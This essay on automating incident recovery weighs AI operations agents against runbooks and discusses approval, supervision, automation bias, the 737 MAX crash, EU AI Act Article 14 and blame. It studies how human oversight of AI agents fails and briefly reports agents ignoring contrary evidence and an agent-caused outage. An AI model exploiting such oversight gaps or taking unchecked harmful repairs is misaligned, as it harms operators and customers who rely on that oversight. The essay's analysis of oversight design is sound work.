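On a test system with 41 services and 11 types of fault, the program made false repairs (ones that failed or made things worse) in 11.2% of cases, compared with 18.3% for a runbook. It sent 36.5% of decisions to people, while the runbook sent none. If these rates are shares of all decisions, as the definitions suggest, handing a random 36.5% of the runbook's decisions to people who made no false repairs would have lowered its rate to about 11.6%. Most of the improvement over the runbook may therefore come from asking people more often rather than from choosing well when to ask. The program learned from the logs of simulated operators, so the results are weak evidence about real operators.

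This design also lets the program act alone more readily when the engineers on duty are busy. That makes sense on an ordinary day with many small incidents, but it is risky in a large outage, when everyone is busy and the system is in an unusual state. The program would then act alone more often just when its predictions are least reliable.

The third approach is to let an agent act alone only when the action is reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies this rule to computer security. The agent may quarantine a mailbox once a second program has checked its reasoning, but a person must approve disconnecting a machine. The agent must also supply a script to reverse each action it proposes. This is the easiest of the rules to explain and audit. However, the paper is inconsistent, because elsewhere it requires a person to approve every change. The reported results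 cover how well and how quickly the system detects attacks, but not whether the reversal scripts work.

None of these three designs has results from repairs to a live commercial service. The wider literature has the same gap. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 and found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

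### Human functions without a substitute

Some of what a person does has no good substitute yet, most importantly, perhaps, noticing that the measurements leave something out. Every design above tests a repair against measures chosen beforehand, such as alerts, delays and error rates, and none of those covers last year's prices. An AI agent could notice the prices, but it might equally ignore them, as the agents in Wang and colleagues' study ignored most of the evidence against their errors.

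An automated procedure also needs a way to detect when its predictions are unreliable. Disagreement among five predictors is a useful warning that a case is unfamiliar, but predictors trained on the same logs may all make the same mistake. People don't reliably notice their own confusion either, but they can ask a colleague with different experience.

People can also use things that nobody provided for the purpose, as they did with a fire engine at Fukushima. A program can use only the equipment that somebody has connected to it, and an agent with strict limits on its permissions can use even less. Better models won't change this, because those limits are deliberate.

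Finally, a recovery sometimes requires a choice between aims that nobody has ranked, as when GitHub's engineers put users' data ahead of restoring service quickly. These choices are hard to settle in advance because the right answer may depend on details such as whether the data at risk are comments or medical records.

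## Oversight and responsibility when recovery is automatic

GitHub's engineers prioritized users' data over restoring service, and a reviewer could ask them the next day what they had known and why they made that choice. When recovery is automatic, the program's designers make such choices months earlier, perhaps without realizing it. Checking whether the program ran as configured reveals little, since GitHub's Orchestrator did exactly that on the night of the outage. Reviewers have to examine the design instead, before an incident and again whenever the system changes.

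### Reviewing assumptions instead of conduct

Each step of a recovery program depends on an assumption. A reviewer can ask for the evidence supporting that assumption, then test what happens when it is false. A review of the bookshop's failover might start with these assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence to ask for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Three missed heartbeats mean the primary is dead | How often the alarm went off last year while customers could still order | Cut only the monitor's connection |
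| The standby is nearly up to date | The longest delay in copying during busy periods | Slow the copying, then stop the primary |
| The old primary holds nothing that the shop needs | Orders found only on the old primary after earlier failovers | Place an order just before the failure and look for it afterwards |

Reviewers of an automated procedure can take weeks and consult specialists, which nobody can do during an incident. But a mistake they miss will recur in every incident of that kind. Their conclusions also go out of date. For example, Buildkite's move to smaller containers used up connections that its autoscaler needed to work safely. A review should therefore list the changes that would require a new review.

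If the design relies on an operator noticing a fault and responding within seconds, reviewers need to test that assumption as thoroughly as they test the software.

### Approval, supervision and review

An organisation can also keep a person involved in the recovery itself, or have people examine it later.

| Arrangement | Time it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Minutes, or longer if the approver is asleep, while the system stays broken | The approver agrees without checking, or nobody can reach the approver |
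| Supervision with power to stop | Less than the time between the first sign of trouble and serious harm | The supervisor notices too late, or the control does not work |
| Review afterwards | None during the incident, then hours or days | The harm is permanent, or reviewers look only at failures |

Approval can stop a needless repair, but it creates a lot of work. Suppose an agent proposes 200 repairs a week, of which four would do harm. Checking each one properly takes five minutes, which adds up to almost 17 hours a week. An engineer with other duties may spend only 20 seconds on each, or just over an hour a week in total. Since 49 out of 50 proposals are fine, the engineer has little reason to expect trouble from the next one. If only 20 of the 200 are hard to reverse, the company could require approval for those alone, and checking them properly would take 100 minutes a week.

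Supervision works only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_act < t_harm,

where the terms on the left are the times a person needs to notice the problem, understand it and stop the system, and t_harm is the time until serious harm. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started dragging the woman before then. At AWS, engineers took hours to disable the harmful failover, but stopping it was still worthwhile because the harm was continuing.

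Reviewing automated actions afterwards suits small, frequent ones. If a program restarts a service needlessly, customers may lose a few seconds, and engineers can correct the rule within a week. Later review is a poor way to control a program that wipes disks, because the data may already be unrecoverable.

Organisations can combine prior approval with later review. Under the US rule for reactor emergencies, for instance, a senior operator approves a departure from the licence and the NRC reviews it later.

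### Why approvers agree

People tend to accept what a machine proposes and to overlook what it fails to report, which psychologists call automation bias. In an early experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it recommended a wrong action, about 65% followed the advice, although other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

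Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
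| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An engineer approving a repair is in a similar position, usually with less time. Adding a second approver may not help much. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the automated aid had missed. In another experiment, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. These were simple laboratory tasks, so the effects may differ in size in a control room.

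A company can measure how often its own engineers catch harmful proposals by occasionally inserting one that the software will not carry out. If an engineer catches 24 of 40 such proposals, the catch rate is 60%. At that rate, between one and two of the four harmful repairs in the earlier example would still go through each week.

### The 737 MAX

An override can work as designed and still fail to prevent an accident. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS did this by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. It was relying on a single sensor when a false reading led to the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people.

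Pilots already had a procedure for a stabilizer that moved by itself. They were to hold the nose up with the control column, use the electric trim switches to move the stabilizer back as needed, and then cut power to its motor with two cutout switches. They then had to adjust it by turning a wheel beside their seats. New instructions after the Lion Air crash emphasised that the cutout switches should stay off.

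Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 and crashed about five minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. The timeline below comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020). Lower stabilizer settings push the nose further down. The setting for take-off was 5.6.

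| Time after lift-off (min:s) | Event | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | The left sensor fails and soon shows 74.5 degrees, while the right one shows about 15 | 5.6 |
| 1:26 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 1:48 | MCAS acts again, and the pilots interrupt it with their electric trim switches | 2.3 afterwards |
| 2:04 | The pilots switch off the stabilizer motor | 2.3 |
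| 2:09 | MCAS sends a third command, which has no effect | 2.3 |
| 3:22 | The first officer tries the wheel and says "It is not working" | 2.3 |
| 4:37 | The recorder shows that the motor has power again, and the pilots make two short trim inputs | 2.3 |
| 4:47 | MCAS acts for about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 5:10 | The recorders stop | |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, since its third command moved nothing. But they also disabled the electric trim the pilots needed to reverse what MCAS had already done. For two and a half minutes, the crew had to pull on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds.

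The wheel was the only remaining way to move the stabilizer. The investigators found that moving it one unit took about 15 turns, so the crew would have needed about 40 turns to restore a neutral setting. In a training simulator with the stabilizer at 2.5, two pilots together could not move the wheel at 250 or 300 knots. Flight 302 was flying faster than 340 knots. On Boeing's test rig in Seattle, turning the wheel at 340 knots took two hands, even though the rig could reproduce only 1.5 of the roughly 2.5 units by which the flight's stabilizer was mis-set.

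The pilots understandably deviated from the procedure when they restored power to the motor. They had turned it off as instructed and could not correct the stabilizer by hand. Longer electric inputs might have worked, because an earlier one had interrupted MCAS. But the crew made only two brief ones, and MCAS activated again about five seconds after the last.

The official investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the accident. In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the BEA, the French agency that helped read the flight recorders, accepts the Ethiopian findings about MCAS but objects to MCAS being given as the only probable cause. It points out that the pilots did not complete the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed, left the engines at take-off thrust, and used too little electric trim. High speed then made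 the forces on the column and wheel unmanageable.

The criticism about trim is strong, because the wheel was easier to turn when the stabilizer was closer to its proper setting. Slowing down would not have been enough by itself. Even at 220 knots, the simulator pilots could not complete one turn of the wheel with the stabilizer at 2.5. They also failed when they tried to fly back and land using only the column and manual thrust.

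The crew's mistakes also do not excuse the design, since the safety case depended on pilots responding correctly. NTSB (2019) found that the accident pilots did not respond as Boeing's hazard assessments had assumed, and that federal guidance on pilots' responses to such failures was inadequate, with no clear direction on allowing for several alarms at once. Flight 302's pilots had a stall warning, conflicting airspeeds, ground warnings and later an overspeed alarm. BEA adds that the airline had sent out information about MCAS with no way to confirm that pilots had read and understood it.

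Reviewers should therefore test an override under the conditions the failure creates, with the alarms sounding. A test on Boeing's rig at 250 knots with the stabilizer properly set would have missed the problem, because a person could turn the wheel with one hand under those conditions.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 14 will soon require human oversight of them. The table summarises the European Commission's *Article 14* and shows what each clause might mean for an agent that repairs systems. The provider develops the agent, and the deployer uses it.

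| Clause | Requirement | For a recovery agent |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, with suitable interfaces | Staff see actions in progress as well as a log afterwards |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Lost sales alone are outside this aim |
| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, autonomy and context, and the provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer | An agent that acts alone needs stronger measures than one that only proposes repairs |
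| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | The provider explains which faults the agent handles badly |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Approvers learn how often people accept wrong proposals |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Staff see the evidence for a diagnosis |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Staff have another way to do the repair, and a working undo |
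| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | The designer has to work out which state is safe |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as policing and border control | Does not apply to ordinary recovery |

Everything in 14(4) applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much to judgement, and the article sets no time within which a person must be able to intervene. If the article applied to MCAS, which was not AI, a provider could argue that the cutout switches satisfy 14(4)(e) because they interrupt the system. A regulator who objected that the pilots still could not recover would have to rely on the word "effectively" in 14(1) or on the requirement for a safe state.

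The duty in 14(4)(b) is also weaker than it looks. If the laboratory results carry over, an approver who knows about automation bias will still miss faults that the agent does not report. A measure of how many bad proposals the approver catches would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules. That regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I.

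Many recovery systems will stay outside Article 14 even then. The European Commission's *Recital 12* states that the Act should not cover systems that only execute rules defined by people. This excludes the typical fixed automated procedure, however dangerous, though other safety laws may still apply to it. An AI operations agent is an AI system under the Act, but Article 14 covers it only if its use is high-risk.

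The European Commission's draft guidance *Critical Infrastructure* concentrates on systems with a direct safety function. It includes AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but not AI that manages trouble tickets or optimises a network. An agent that restores an online shop's database would therefore probably fall outside Article 14.

For electricity grids, the guidance excludes a system that warns the control centre of a likely outage, partly because an operator decides what to do. That reason would not apply to an agent that switched the power itself. An agent's authority to act may therefore help determine whether its owner must provide human oversight under this law.

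### Reactors without an operator at the controls

US rules have traditionally required a licensed operator to be at a nuclear reactor's controls whenever the reactor is running. In October 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed more flexible rules for advanced reactors. Some plants could use "generally licensed" operators, whom the company would train and test under an approved programme and who would not need individual NRC licences. These plants would have to meet their safety limits without any human action to control an accident.

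Designers have to show that nobody needs to take over, for instance because natural circulation will cool the core. This is a stricter test than showing that somebody can. Meeting it also makes remote operation easier to justify, because the reactor would stay safe if the operator lost the connection. But the proof depends on designers having thought of the relevant accidents. The newest federal rules sensibly keep the right to depart from the licence in case designers have missed one.

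### Who takes the blame

When recovery steps run automatically, it is harder to say who is responsible for a bad result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Control over an automated system may be spread among designers, managers and software, but courts and the public look for an individual who made a mistake, and the operator is the easiest to find. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France 447.

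A later case fits the argument fairly well. In 2018 one of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, which people do badly. Amazon similarly drew attention to an engineer's permissions when it described the Kiro outage as user error.

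The usual reply is that someone must still hold final authority, because an emergency may require a quick choice between bad options, and if responsibility is shared vaguely, everyone may wait for somebody else. At Fukushima, the plant manager and headquarters disagreed about injecting seawater while a reactor overheated. Accountability can also make people more attentive, as it did for the students working with an automated aid.

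Both arguments are reasonable, and an organisation can accept both by matching responsibility to control. The organisation can fairly hold an engineer responsible for approving a harmful repair if the engineer had the evidence, enough time and a real option to refuse. If a manager expected the engineer to handle 200 approvals a week in an hour of spare time, the manager bears much of the responsibility. The people who approved the design should answer for its assumptions, including those about what an operator can do.

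Writing this down before an incident would help, because afterwards everyone has a reason to play down their own role. It would also discourage companies from adding an approval step mainly to have somebody to blame.

### What deviations reveal

Automation also removes a source of information about the procedure. One operator in the petrochemical study by Ashraf and colleagues preferred to inspect the bottom of a rail car before filling it, because the bottom hatches were sometimes broken and dirt or water inside could contaminate the product. If several operators do this, whoever wrote the procedure can learn that the inspection belongs earlier. A program would fill the car in the written order and record every step as successful.

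Ashraf and colleagues suggest that different deviations indicate different problems. Frequent extra safety checks may mean that the procedure controls a risk badly, while frequent changes of order may mean that the workflow is poorly designed. If workers have long used another method, the written procedure may be out of date. The researchers have not tested whether acting on these deviations improves safety. The deviations are also useful only if workers report them, and the surveyed European pilots often did not.

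For a fixed program, engineers have to look for other signs that a step fits badly. Useful records would include:

- how close each reading came to its limit, such as a standby 29 seconds behind when the limit is 30
- measurements that should have agreed but did not
- every action that a person blocked, with the reason
- anything a person changed by hand in the next day or so on the systems that the program had repaired

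The last of these may be the most informative. If staff re-enter missing orders after every third failover, something is wrong with the failover, even though the program reports success each time.

Experienced engineers could also review a sample of recorded recoveries and, before learning how each one ended, mark every point where they would have deviated from the procedure. The sample has to be fairly large. If a step fits badly in 2% of recoveries, 50 randomly chosen records have a 64% chance of including such a case, and 150 have a 95% chance. The engineers may still miss the problem if the log doesn't record something they would have noticed on the spot, such as a broken hatch.

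AI agents can deviate from the runbook, and software can automatically compare their commands with it. If an agent adds the same check in 40 incidents, the runbook may need that check. But this repetition is weaker evidence than several workers independently making the same change, because every copy of the agent may have the same habit. An engineer should find out whether the check ever changed the outcome before adding it to the runbook.
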